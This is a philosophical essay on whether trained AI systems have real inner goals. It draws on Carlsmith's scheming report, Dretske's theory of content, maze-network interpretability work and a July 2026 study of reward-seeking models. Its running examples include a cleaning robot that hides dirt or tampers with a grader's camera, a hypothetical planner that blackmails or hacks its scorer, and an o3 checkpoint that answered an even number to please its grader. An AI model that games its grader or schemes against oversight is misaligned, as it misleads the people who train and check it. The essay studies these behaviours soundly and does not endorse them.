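3. Even if a network contains an explicit objective, that objective need not describe what the whole system does.

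The first premise may be true, but it doesn't show that behaviour is more basic. Even if any two diseases produced different symptoms in at least some patients, the symptoms wouldn't be more basic than the diseases, because the diseases cause them. Belrose and Pope add that a change of goal would have no practical consequences if it didn't change behaviour in any situation. This is right for a frozen policy, but if training continues, two networks with the same policy and different weights can respond differently to the same update, so an inner difference can matter before it affects behaviour.

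One can also reduce goals to mechanisms in the network instead of to behaviour. Belrose and Pope mention this option in a footnote and concede that their argument is not airtight.

The second premise concerns a picture of the mind that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes in a report on scheming. In this picture, an AI has a "goal-achieving engine" and a "goal slot", and changing the contents of the slot gives the AI a new goal but leaves it equally capable. If the cleaning robot worked like this, engineers could replace "clean floor" with "clean report" and it would immediately start planning around the camera.

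Belrose and Pope doubt that training would build such a system. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a network ready for any goal has to store information that is useless for its present one. A robot that only ever cleans floors does better with shortcuts for cleaning floors than with general knowledge that would also help it deceive cameras.

This is a good reason not to expect a separate goal component that engineers could replace, but a weaker reason to expect no inner goals at all. Evolution also shaped whole organisms without training each part separately, and they still developed organs. People don't obviously have a separate part that holds their goals either, but some changes to a person's brain would presumably make them pursue different things.

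### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope support the third premise with an imaginary system that plans operations for a hospital and has about as explicit an inner objective as a system can have. A language model proposes N plans. A classifier then estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

What the system does also depends on N and on the language model. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is a freak plan, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre all day and never operate, and the classifier gives these plans the lowest scores because cleaning rarely featured in past lawsuits. With N = 10, a freak plan appears about 0.1% of the time, and the system usually picks a cautious version of an ordinary operation. With N = 100,000, one appears almost every time (1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%), and the hospital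 stops operating on anyone. The inner objective is the same in both cases. "Operate carefully" is a fair description of the first system, but "avoid lawsuits" is a poor description of the second, because a hospital that never treats its surgical patients would probably be sued.

Belrose and Pope argue that a larger N would not make the system scheme either. Blackmailing the administrator into cancelling all surgery might prevent lawsuits, but the classifier learned from ordinary hospital plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give an extreme score to blackmail or to a plan to hack the server and change the scores. The system picks the plan with the best current score and does not select plans for their effect on later scores.

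The cleaning robot could work similarly. Suppose it predicts a picture of the floor for each plan and picks the plan with the barest floor. It would push dirt under the rug, just like a robot that aims for a "clean" report. But it would leave a smudged lens alone, because wiping the lens would not make the predicted floor any barer. So a robot can choose plans by an inner score without trying to influence the grader, and the engineers could not tell from its use of the rug whether it was trying to influence the grader or only following such a score.

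A goal realist can accept all of this. The classifier's score explains why the planner with a large N fills the day with cleaning, and the engineers' only mistake was to call that score "the risk of a lawsuit". The example also favours the reductionist, because the language model proposes plans without knowing anything about the classifier. A planner that learned what scores well and wrote its proposals accordingly would search much more effectively. Belrose and Pope accept that real inner search would be more elaborate than theirs, but they think it would still consist of selecting computations by a classifier's scores. Their example refutes the idea that finding an objective inside a system is enough to predict what the system will do, but it doesn't show that inner objectives never help with the prediction.

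### Behaviour in likely situations

Belrose and Pope conclude that training only has to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to encounter. They think such systems have the right aims for practical purposes, even if no fact settles exactly what those aims are, just as no fact may settle whether the frog in Jerry Fodor's example snaps at flies or at black dots.

Critics of the essay asked which situations count as likely. The engineers trained the cleaning robot in rooms without rugs because they didn't think of rugs, and they could have added some if they had known that customers owned them. Human evolution is a warning that behaviour can change in a new environment. Natural selection gave people desires that led them to have plenty of children in the environment where those desires evolved, but in modern South Korea the birth rate has fallen below one child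 per woman.

Motives seem most useful for predicting behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. In the behavioural selection model, fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges behave alike in training, but a schemer will look for chances to gain power that a kludge would not recognise. Likewise, knowing that a person wants children helps to predict what they will do in circumstances they have never faced.

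Carlsmith objects that reductionism leaves out the way explicit goals explain action. A person buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, and they have in mind both the goal and how the flight will achieve it. He argues that if AIs reason about their goals as people do when they plan, they have goals in a fairly full sense. He accepts that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a weaker sense.

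Belrose and Pope have a partial answer. They don't deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals, and they list as an open question which habits become more influential in unfamiliar situations. But their first premise is that a difference in goals must affect behaviour in *some possible* situation, while their conclusion is about behaviour in *likely* ones. A robot that wants clean floors and a robot that wants "clean" reports behave differently in rug rooms, so they can have different goals under the first premise. If rug rooms are unlikely, this difference doesn't matter under the conclusion. A reductionist who cares about rare accidents should therefore accept the premise but reject the conclusion.

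### Two separate questions

Whether goals are inner states or descriptions of behaviour is a separate question from whether the robot has a definite goal. Realists and reductionists can each hold that it does or that it doesn't.

| | The robot has a definite goal | The robot has no definite goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal reductionism** | It uses the bin in every kind of rug room and ignores every smudge, so "aims at clean floors" sums up its dispositions | It uses the bin in some rooms and the rug in others, and several summaries fit equally well |
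| **Goal realism** | One inner state ranks its plans by how clean the floor will be, and its choices follow that ranking | One inner state ranks its plans, but nothing settles whether the state stands for a clean floor or for a floor that looks clean |

A reductionist in the top left cell can say that the robot definitely aims at clean floors, because its dispositions are uniform. A realist in the bottom right cell has found the state that produces the robot's choices but still can't say what the robot aims at. So an argument for reductionism doesn't by itself show that goals are indeterminate, and someone with evidence of an inner state still needs evidence that the goal is definite.

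### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of a view close to reductionism. We take what he called the *intentional stance* when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought that if these predictions are reliable and hard to get in any simpler way, the system has those beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it.

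On this view, one description of a goal can still be objectively better than another. In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list, even one with some errors. Suppose the frozen robot uses the bin in 950 of 1,000 rug rooms. "It aims at clean floors", plus a list of 50 exceptions, is much shorter than a list of all 1,000 choices. "It aims at 'clean' reports" would need 950 exceptions, so it is a far worse description.

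Suppose someone proposes the rule "It puts dirt in the nearest container it can see", which also correctly predicts the robot's behaviour in 950 rooms but fails in a different 50. Dennett accepted that two such descriptions could be equally good, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the true account of what the system believes or wants. This indeterminacy arises only where rival descriptions do about equally well, so anyone who claims it for a particular robot has to produce the rivals.

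### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a measure that scores how directed a system is at a goal by how well we can predict its actions if we assume it is trying to achieve that goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

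Their main objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or cheese now but not later. For any goal with conditions p₁ to pₙ, there is another that adds a condition pₙ₊₁. The robot's record likewise fits "a clean floor", "a clean floor by morning" and "a clean floor with the chairs where they were".

This makes it hard to list every candidate goal, but it doesn't prove that the mouse's goal is indeterminate. If two of the goals require different actions, a test could separate them. For example, an experimenter can offer cheese that the mouse can only eat tomorrow and see whether the mouse still runs. There will always be more tests to do, as with any hypothesis.

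Measurement is even harder when there are other agents. If one mouse sees a second mouse walking away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the second is bluffing or just bad at following a smell, and the second may be trying to work out the same thing about the first. The calculations soon become too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly say that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

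They also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

The experiment supports much less than this, because it showed only that one way of reading the weights failed. The networks' task, sorting points into two groups, is also hardly a goal. The weights must contain the relevant information in some form, since they determine how each network sorts. Someone could probably have told the two kinds of network apart by running them on examples from both tasks.

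Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals a relation between a system and the framework we use to model it. That may be true without making the result subjective. A train's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the ground, there is a fact about how fast it is going.

### Stable enough to want something

Reductionists and realists both require some stability before they credit a system with a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss this requirement for language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, using two philosophical views that roughly match reductionism and realism. *Interpretationists*, including Dennett, hold that a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough and desires explain it best. *Representationalists* also require inner states that represent the world and have the right effects on behaviour.

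Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to both is that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a language model does. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour.

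Under the first reply, language models easily count as having desires, but developers get little of what they wanted, because they could infer nothing about the next conversation from a model's goal in this one. The second reply would be important if true. Where user ratings supply the reward, a model that wants to please users is closer to wanting the signal than the outcome. But "pleasing the user" can explain almost any answer after the fact, so the claim needs support from cases where a true answer and a pleasing one differ, and the model gives the pleasing one however the user words the question.

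Experiments with older versions of ChatGPT show that such behaviour can be hard to interpret. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. ChatGPT based on GPT-3 made more generous offers if it had already played the responder, while the GPT-4 version did not change its offers. Goldstein and Levinstein see signs of strategic planning in these games. The GPT-3 result could equally be a sign of instability, since a model with a settled aim need not change its offer after playing the responder.

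Agents that write software are better candidates for having goals, because they split a task into parts, write and test code, and change the plan when it fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still have reservations. The user supplies the goal, the agents they describe start each session without memories, and several layers of training and instruction influence the agents at once. The first is not a strong objection, since employees also get many of their goals from other people. The last matters more, because competing influences may leave no single ranking of what the agent wants. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, and mention that there may be no determinate fact about how our existing concepts of mind apply to language models.

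They expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a network.

### Telling a desire from a belief

Inspection only helps if researchers know what they are looking for. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding active concepts isn't enough to identify a goal. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a complete proposition isn't enough, because a system can believe it, want it or merely suppose it. If engineers find that the cleaning robot represents "the report will read 'clean'", the robot may be predicting that report without wanting it.

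Chalmers therefore proposes *thought logging*, a long-term project to build tools that record an AI's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. In an example that The Decoder reproduces, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but a partial one might be feasible. Chalmers uses "goal" broadly enough to include a thermostat's target temperature, so the project does not depend on whether AIs have minds.

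The conference paper *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a problem from Quine against this proposal. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might make equally good sense of everything an AI does. There would then be no single correct log to recover, and what the tool recorded would depend on choices its designers had already made.

How serious this is depends on what evidence the interpreter may use. Chalmers compares two versions, both from the 1970s, of the task of working out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, whereas David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the stranger. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that Davidson's interpreter can't identify a reward function. It doesn't show the same for Lewis's interpreter, who can also look at how the agent arrives at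 its choices.

Some rival logs remain even when the interpreter can use the internal facts, such as the pair that differ only by a reversed sign, but a safety engineer could use either one. The objection would be much more worrying if two equally good logs of the same robot led to different predictions about what it would do with a rug. Nobody has shown that this happens when the interpreter has those facts.

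### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside a small network from the same work as the CoinRun agents. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

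The network's choices could be partly predicted from distances in the maze. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. Even after the researchers allowed for the length of the actual route, the network was more likely to reach the cheese when it was closer to the fork in a straight line. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

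They then looked about halfway through the network, where it has 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By eye, the researchers picked out 11 channels in which the high numbers moved with the cheese.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' values with those from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

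The researchers could also steer the network by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. When they set a single number in one channel to a high value, the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

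Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. Chalmers's distinction suggests that they can also be read as functioning like a belief. On this reading, the channels carry information about where the cheese is, and the edit gives the network false information about the cheese's position. Similarly, telling a hungry man that the restaurant is on the left will make him turn left without changing what he wants.

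Another of their experiments fits this reading. The researchers recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran. The network largely ignored the cheese, often behaving as if it could not see any. Adding the difference did not make the network seek cheese more. That would be surprising if the difference measured how strongly the network aimed at cheese, but it makes sense if the difference mostly signals that cheese is there.

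If the channels represent the position of the cheese, whatever makes the network go there must lie elsewhere, perhaps spread across the later layers. There may be no separate state for wanting cheese. A reductionist would say that the network has two tendencies, one to approach nearby cheese and one to head for the corner, and the experiments give a realist no strong reason to disagree.

### What an inner state must do to count as a goal

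An internal state of a network isn't necessarily a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity with a 1.7% error rate, but nobody would say that the model wants the pieces to be arranged that way.

The state must also affect what the system does. Replacing or editing the state is a good way to test this, and the 11 cheese channels pass. But beliefs affect behaviour too, so a goal must also keep the system directed at the same result when the facts about how to get that result change.

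Suppose the engineers find a number in the robot's network that seems to predict, for each plan, whether the report will read "clean". They could run three tests:

- They raise the number for the bin and lower it for the rug. If the robot switches from the rug to the bin, the number affects its choices.
- They leave the number alone and replace the rug with a sheet of clear plastic. The number for hiding dirt should fall, since the camera would now see the dirt, and the robot should change to the bin. If it goes on pushing dirt under the plastic, it has a habit that the number doesn't control.
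- They clean the floor and smudge the lens. If the number rises for plans that include wiping the lens, and the robot wipes it, then the same state has led to a completely different action for the sake of the same report.

A robot that passed all three would give a realist good evidence of an inner goal, and the state would help predict what the robot does in untested rooms. A robot that passed only the first might have a state that matters only in rug rooms, which is closer to one of Belrose and Pope's habits. Many cases could fall in between, with no obvious point at which a collection of habits becomes a goal.

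The state need not represent the result. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked how far an animal had progressed through a task, and the mice did not need a separate representation of the goal to reach it. A cleaning robot might have a state that tracks how much of the job is left. In the training rooms, a finished job means both a clean floor and a report that reads "clean", so if the engineers found such a state, they still would not know which of the two counts as finishing.

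Reductionists can accept these tests too, since each is about how the robot would behave after some change. They would still deny that the state is a goal apart from its effects on behaviour, but they would have the same reasons as the realist to expect the robot to wipe the lens.

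## Whether a state is about the world or about the sensor

If engineers find a state in the robot's network that tracks how much of the job is left, they still have to work out what that state is about. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over a similar question about animals. When a toad sees a worm, certain cells in its midbrain fire and the toad snaps. Most people would say the firing is about the worm, but whenever a toad sees a worm, there is also a worm-shaped image on its retina, and it isn't obvious why the firing is not about the image.

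A state's *content* is what it is about. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that psychologists can agree on what an animal responds to and how it behaves, and still disagree about what it represents. The same disagreement can arise about a number in the middle of the robot's network, because nobody chose its meaning the way the engineers chose the meaning of "clean" in the grader's report.

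### Which cause, which property, which link

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever reliably causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists cases that count against this. A fox in poor light may cause the state a person normally has on seeing a dog. We want to call this a mistake, but on this theory the state is about dogs-or-foxes, so the person has correctly noticed a dog-or-fox. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

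The toad example raises two more problems. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes a disagreement among philosophers who all accept that the cells are about the thing in front of the toad. Some say the cells represent it as a worm, and others say as food. Karen Neander says they represent it as something small and long that moves in the direction of its length. This is the *vertical problem*, which concerns what property a state attributes to its object. The *distality problem* concerns which object the state is about. Light from the worm forms an image on the retina, which sends signals along the optic nerve to the cells. The cells might be about any link in this chain.

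| Problem | Toad | Cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | A worm, or a worm-or-strip-of-cardboard | Dirt, or dirt-or-dark-floor-tile |
| Vertical | A worm, food, or a small long moving thing | A clean floor, or a floor that looks bare |
| Distality | The worm, or its image on the retina | The floor, or a signal that the floor causes |

The choice between outcome and signal has the same form as the distality problem, because the state of the floor is distinct from the grader's report and causes it. The parallel isn't exact, because the retinal image lies between the worm and the toad's cells, whereas the robot may never observe the grader's report, which lies between the floor and the reward.

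Hiding dirt under a rug, by itself, can raise the vertical problem instead. A robot that does this may have a state that is correctly about the floor but attributes the wrong property to it, representing it as bare-looking rather than clean. This is true of the robot that picked its plans by how bare the floor would look, and so ignored smudged lenses.

Experiments can help with the vertical problem. Balthazar reports in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that the toad's cells fire at a small, long piece of cardboard that moves like a worm, but not at food that lacks this shape and movement. That supports Neander's answer. The same method doesn't help with distality. The cells will fire at anything that puts the right image on the retina and won't fire at a worm that puts no image there, so the method would always favour the cause nearest to the cells.

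### Fodor's frogs and Rosenberg's reply

An animal's history might settle what its states are about. Frogs snap at flies, and eating flies helps them survive. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, asks whether this could make it true that a frog snaps at flies rather than at small black dots. Where frogs live, the black dots in the air are mostly flies, so a frog that snaps at dots catches as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies, and is as likely to survive.

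Fodor separates *selecting* from *selecting for*. If a process selects frogs that catch flies, and the flies are black dots, then it also selects frogs that catch black dots. Selecting *for* something is more specific, as in his example of a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell, where the flowers that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots. She selects for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind, and if short-rooted flowers sold better she would breed those. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor concludes that it can't select for one content over another when the two always occur together.

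The engineers want clean floors, but their intentions are not part of the reinforcement learning update rule. Similarly, the intentions of a grandmother who breeds zinnias determine what she selects for but have no effect on what a zinnia does.

Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, accepts that selection can't make such choices but draws a different conclusion. He argues that nature only selects *against*. The environment removes organisms that do badly enough, and the rest survive with their neutral traits and even harmful ones that are linked to useful ones. If a harmful gene sits beside a useful one on a chromosome, selection can't remove the harmful gene until some accident separates the two. Likewise, a frog whose brain state means "fly" and a frog whose state means "fly or airgun pellet" will both survive if no pellets ever go past.

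Fodor took this as a defect in Darwin's theory. Rosenberg thinks there was never anything to choose, because brain states do not have contents as precise as the sentences we use to describe them. The disjunction problem, he writes, is "a fact of life for biological creatures like us". (Belrose and Pope rely on this reply when they deny that AIs have precise inner goals.)

The conclusion depends on Rosenberg's premise that only selection, over generations or through learning, could give a brain state its content. If how a brain works now also helps determine that content, there may be a fact about what the state represents even when its history of selection doesn't settle the question.

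Rosenberg's own biology also allows finer distinctions than his conclusion suggests. Haemoglobin both carries oxygen and is red in all the animals that have it, yet he holds that selection would act against a molecule that carried oxygen badly, but not against one merely because it wasn't red. Likewise, selection would act against frogs that missed the flies, but not against frogs that ignored every other kind of dot. To that extent, the history of selection supports the view that the frog's state is about flies.

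For the robot, this test favours the report over the clean floor as the aim. The robot would still have got its reward if the report had read "clean" over a dirty floor, and would have got nothing if the report had read "dirty" over a clean floor. The report plays the same role for the robot as the fly does for the frog. In the other training run, where an infallible inspector issued the reward, the same test favours the clean floor, even though the two robots have identical weights. A philosopher who ties content to history can accept that these robots have different aims, but then knowing a robot's aim would not help the engineers predict what it will do with a rug.

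### Dretske's argument from several routes

In 1986 the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an answer that depends on how many ways an animal has of detecting something.

Dretske began with a creature that has only one way of detecting the conditions it needs. Some marine bacteria contain a magnet and swim along the earth's magnetic field. Feser (2010) describes how, in the northern hemisphere, this takes them towards magnetic north and away from surface water, which has too much oxygen for them to thrive. A bar magnet held nearby sends them the wrong way. We could say that the bacterium's inner state represents oxygen-free water, and that the bar magnet has made it misrepresent where that water is. We could equally say that the state represents the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the state is correct and the bacterium is merely unlucky. Dretske admitted that nothing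 decides between these descriptions, and Garson quotes him as finding "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

A kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either the image on its retina (S₁) or the effect of the rattle on its ear (S₂) is enough to cause the inner state that makes it flee (R). R occurs just as readily when the rat only hears the snake as when it only sees it, so R is about neither S₁ nor S₂. S₁ and S₂ have the snake in common, so we would naturally say that R is about the snake.

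The remaining option is that R is about "S₁ or S₂", a list of sensory effects. Dretske replies that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat learns to recognise the snake's smell, S₃ can cause R as well, and other signs may do so later. The list keeps growing while R keeps doing the same job, so no fixed list can be its content.

One could reasonably object that the content changes with learning, so that R was about "S₁ or S₂" until the rat learned the smell and has been about "S₁, S₂ or S₃" since then. Garson thinks that Dretske's own wording invites this objection, and repairs the argument. On his version, the rat's mechanism has the function of producing R in response to whatever signs the rat's learning recruits, rather than to any particular list. The dissertation *Naturalizing Semantics*, however, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning and unchanging meaning does not secure the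 possibility of misrepresentation.

Garson's repair seems right, but it makes what R is about depend heavily on how the rat adopts new signs. If the rat adopts a smell because it occurs with snakes, that supports saying that R is about snakes. If it adopts any smell that occurs with being startled, R may be about something broader.

### Constancy mechanisms

Another philosopher, Peter Schulte, proposed in 2018 that a single sense can be enough if it has a *constancy mechanism*, which keeps an inner state steady while the sensory input changes. In his example, a worm-like object one centimetre high takes up 2 degrees of the toad's visual field when it is far away and 32 degrees when it is close. The toad's cells fire in both cases, so an object of that size is present each time even though the image varies.

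To exclude long lists of images, Schulte adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the one least like an arbitrary list. If several causes are equally natural, the state represents the one nearest to it in the causal chain. Suppose that certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and that toads evolved to snap only at red ones because toads need potassium. "Red speck" and "potassium-rich snack" are equally natural, so on Schulte's account the toad's state represents the red speck, which is the nearer cause.

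Garson objects to all three parts of Schulte's proposal. He argues that a constancy mechanism is only one way for many inputs to lead to one state, and that Schulte's argument for it supports Dretske's more general version just as well. He calls the rule against lists ad hoc, whereas Dretske merely observes that some animals learn. He also considers the choice between redness and potassium a case of the vertical problem, because everyone already agrees that the state is about the insect. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte, 2022) defends the proposal against Garson's alternative. The dispute matters less for a robot with one camera than it may seem, because Dretske also allowed that a single sense might use several different signs.

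Balthazar's objections are more worrying, because they threaten the idea that the object is the only common factor. He first imagines a species whose visual system could cope with changes in lighting but whose ancestors always lived in the same light. Every time the system helped them survive, the same kind of light reached the eye, so the light was as constant a cause as the object. Because no ancestor used the constancy mechanism, its existence doesn't determine whether the visual state is about the object or the light reaching the eye. Balthazar calls this a minor complaint, and Schulte could answer it by requiring that the ancestors used the mechanism.

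His main objection concerns how constancy mechanisms work. Suppose a simple visual system treats whatever reflects the most light as white, and it faces a white surface and a darker one that reflects half as much. When the lamp is dimmed, both surfaces send less light to the eye, but the white one still sends the most, so the system still sees it as white, as a constancy mechanism should. But the incoming light also had a brightest patch both times, and that is a property of the light, not of the surface.

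Schulte could answer that the colour of a surface is a more natural property than a relation between patches of light. Balthazar replies that colour depends on relations too, because an atom absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between an electron's present energy level and a free higher one. It is hard to see why a relation between energy levels should be more natural than one between patches of light. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, find that newer theories based on information also pick the wrong point in the causal chain as what a state represents.

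This objection applies fully to neural networks. If a state in the robot's network depends only on the camera picture, then some formula over the pixels is true exactly when the state is active, because the network itself computes one. So "a picture that satisfies this formula" is always available as a common factor. It may be very complicated, and most people would prefer "dirt" for that reason, but Dretske's first two steps don't provide this preference for natural contents.

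### Three cleaning robots

Suppose three robots each have an inner state, D, that normally becomes active when dirt is nearby and sends the robot to fetch it.

The first robot has a single camera. If every training room had the same lamp and the camera always looked down from the same height, this robot resembles the bacterium, and Dretske would say that nothing determines whether D is about dirt or about dark patches in the picture. If the light and the distance varied a great deal in training and D stayed reliable, Schulte would say that D is about dirt. The engineers can at least find out which kind of training their robot had.

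The second robot also has a sensor that picks up the crunch of grit under its wheels. It relies on this sensor in dark rooms, and on the camera on thick carpet, where grit makes no sound. Either sensor can activate D on its own, and dirt is their common cause. In the rug room, this robot's D becomes active when it drives over a rug with grit beneath it, even though the picture shows only rug, so it would be unreasonable to say that D is about the picture.

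The third robot can learn new signs while it works. It might discover that ants gather where sugar has spilled, and then treat ants as a sign of a sticky floor. A frozen policy can do this if it has memory, like the network that learned which lever was currently giving rewards. D then has no fixed list of triggers. A sceptic could still write a formula over the robot's whole history of inputs, but nobody could use it to describe or predict anything.

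So the third robot has the best claim to a state that is about something beyond its sensors. Whether that something is the floor or the report depends on how the robot adopts new signs. Suppose the grader beeps whenever it reports "dirty", and the robot adopts as a sign whatever tends to come before a beep, while another robot of the same type adopts whatever tends to come before grit under its wheels. In training both learn about ants and crumbs, because every beep comes with real dirt. If somebody then smudges the grader's lens, so that it reports "dirty" when the floor is clean, the first robot will learn to treat smudges as a sign and the second won't. Because the robots can learn new signs, D isn't tied to a fixed list of sensory effects, but what they learn in the training rooms fits the floor and the report equally well.

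Dretske's later theory, from 1988, has the same trouble with this robot. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, which itself bases content on how a system would learn from its errors, explains the theory as follows. Reinforcement learning gives an inner state control over behaviour because the state indicates something useful, and the state thereby acquires the function of representing that thing. The theory then faces a dilemma about what "indicates" means. On the strict reading, state N indicates F only if

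P(F | N) = 1

in the situations where learning took place. This gives definite contents, but it implies that the animal never makes a mistake while learning. On a looser reading mistakes are possible, but a bird's state may then indicate "housefly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck", each to some degree, and nothing chooses between them.

The cleaning robot is a hard case even for the strict reading, because the floor and the report matched in all 10,000 episodes. Any state that perfectly indicated one at the end of an episode therefore also perfectly indicated the other.

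### From representing to pursuing

So far this section has discussed what a state represents, but the engineers want to know what the robot pursues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that the two are connected, because a person can't desire chocolate unless their mind somehow represents chocolate. Similarly, a robot that represents only its own camera picture can't want a clean floor in any sense that requires representing one. It might still reliably choose clean floors, which is enough for an aim on the dispositional account. But if an aim has to be an inner state that is about its object, Dretske's argument helps show which robots could aim at a clean floor.

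It doesn't show which robots do. Suppose the second robot pushes grit under the rug, drives over it, and hears the crunch. D correctly becomes active, and the robot leaves for the next room because the report will read "clean". Its representation of the floor is accurate, but the robot doesn't aim at a clean floor. It uses the representation only to work out what to hide. A robot that deliberately deceives a grader needs accurate information about where the dirt is, so better sensors may make a robot better at both cleaning and cheating.

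Dretske's method does carry over to goals, but in reverse. Instead of many routes leading from an object to one inner state, many routes lead from the robot to one result. If the bin is full, the robot may use a dustpan or carry the dirt outdoors. Because no single action occurs every time, putting things in the bin is not its aim. This helps separate ends from means, but it doesn't show whether the robot aims at a clean floor or a "clean" report, since the dustpan and the trip outdoors both produce both unless the floor and the report diverge.

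### The grader is also part of the world

Dretske's argument gives a reason to think that a robot's states are about things beyond its own camera, but no reason to think that they are about the floor rather than the grader's report. The report is an event in another machine, not a sensory effect in the robot, and the robot can track it as it tracks dirt. The robot might hear the beep, read the word "dirty" on a screen, or see an engineer frown. If each of these can activate the same state, and the robot can learn further signs, then by Dretske's reasoning the state is about the report.

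How much this matters depends on what the robot can observe and what it knows. A robot that never observes the report and knows nothing about graders has many views of the floor but no separate way to detect the report. It may have habits that happen to improve the report, but there is little reason to say that any of its states is about the report. But a robot controlled by a language model trained on text about graders can reason about a report it has never seen.

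The hardest robot to interpret uses both kinds of route. Suppose D becomes active when the robot sees dirt and also when it hears the "dirty" beep. Both routes lead back to the dirt, because the grader beeps when its camera picks up dirt. Dretske's argument therefore implies that D is about dirt and that the beep is one more sign of it. But a robot that cared only about reports could have a state with the same triggers, and for that robot dirt would be a sign that a beep is coming. Theories that define what a state is about by what caused it are poorly suited to this second case, because the beep has not happened yet when the robot sees the dirt.

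The difference between the two robots shows when their evidence conflicts, for example when the robot has inspected a spotless floor and the beep sounds anyway. D may stay active in either robot, since even one that cares about dirt might trust the grader's camera more than its own. The robot's next action is more informative. If it searches the floor again, it is treating the beep as evidence about dirt. If it goes straight to the grader's camera without checking the floor, it is more likely trying to stop the beep than to remove dirt.

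## Experiments that set outcome and signal in conflict

What a cleaning robot does when the grader beeps over a spotless floor reveals something about its aim, because the floor and the grader's verdict then call for different actions. Researchers can create the same kind of conflict for a language model by changing what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research did this in experiments published in July 2026. The outcome in these experiments is what users or developers want, and the signal is the grader's verdict.

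### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The team defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high reward without any idea of a grader, so high reward alone does not count as reward-seeking. The grader might be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in everyday use. The researchers measure reward-seeking by asking how much the model's behaviour would change if its beliefs about the grader were different.

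In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late *checkpoint* (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 answered 4. Like the rug room, this example sets the outcome and the signal in conflict, but it is a poor basis for measurement because a capable model may recognise such an obvious conflict as a test and give whatever answer it thinks the tester wants.

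The researchers therefore kept the claim about the grader out of the prompt and trained it into the model. In *synthetic document finetuning*, a language model writes thousands of fake articles, memos and textbook passages that treat some claim as true, and researchers train the model under study to predict the text of these documents. Højmark's team used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents describe what graders or other people prefer, but never an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could have copied that behavior.

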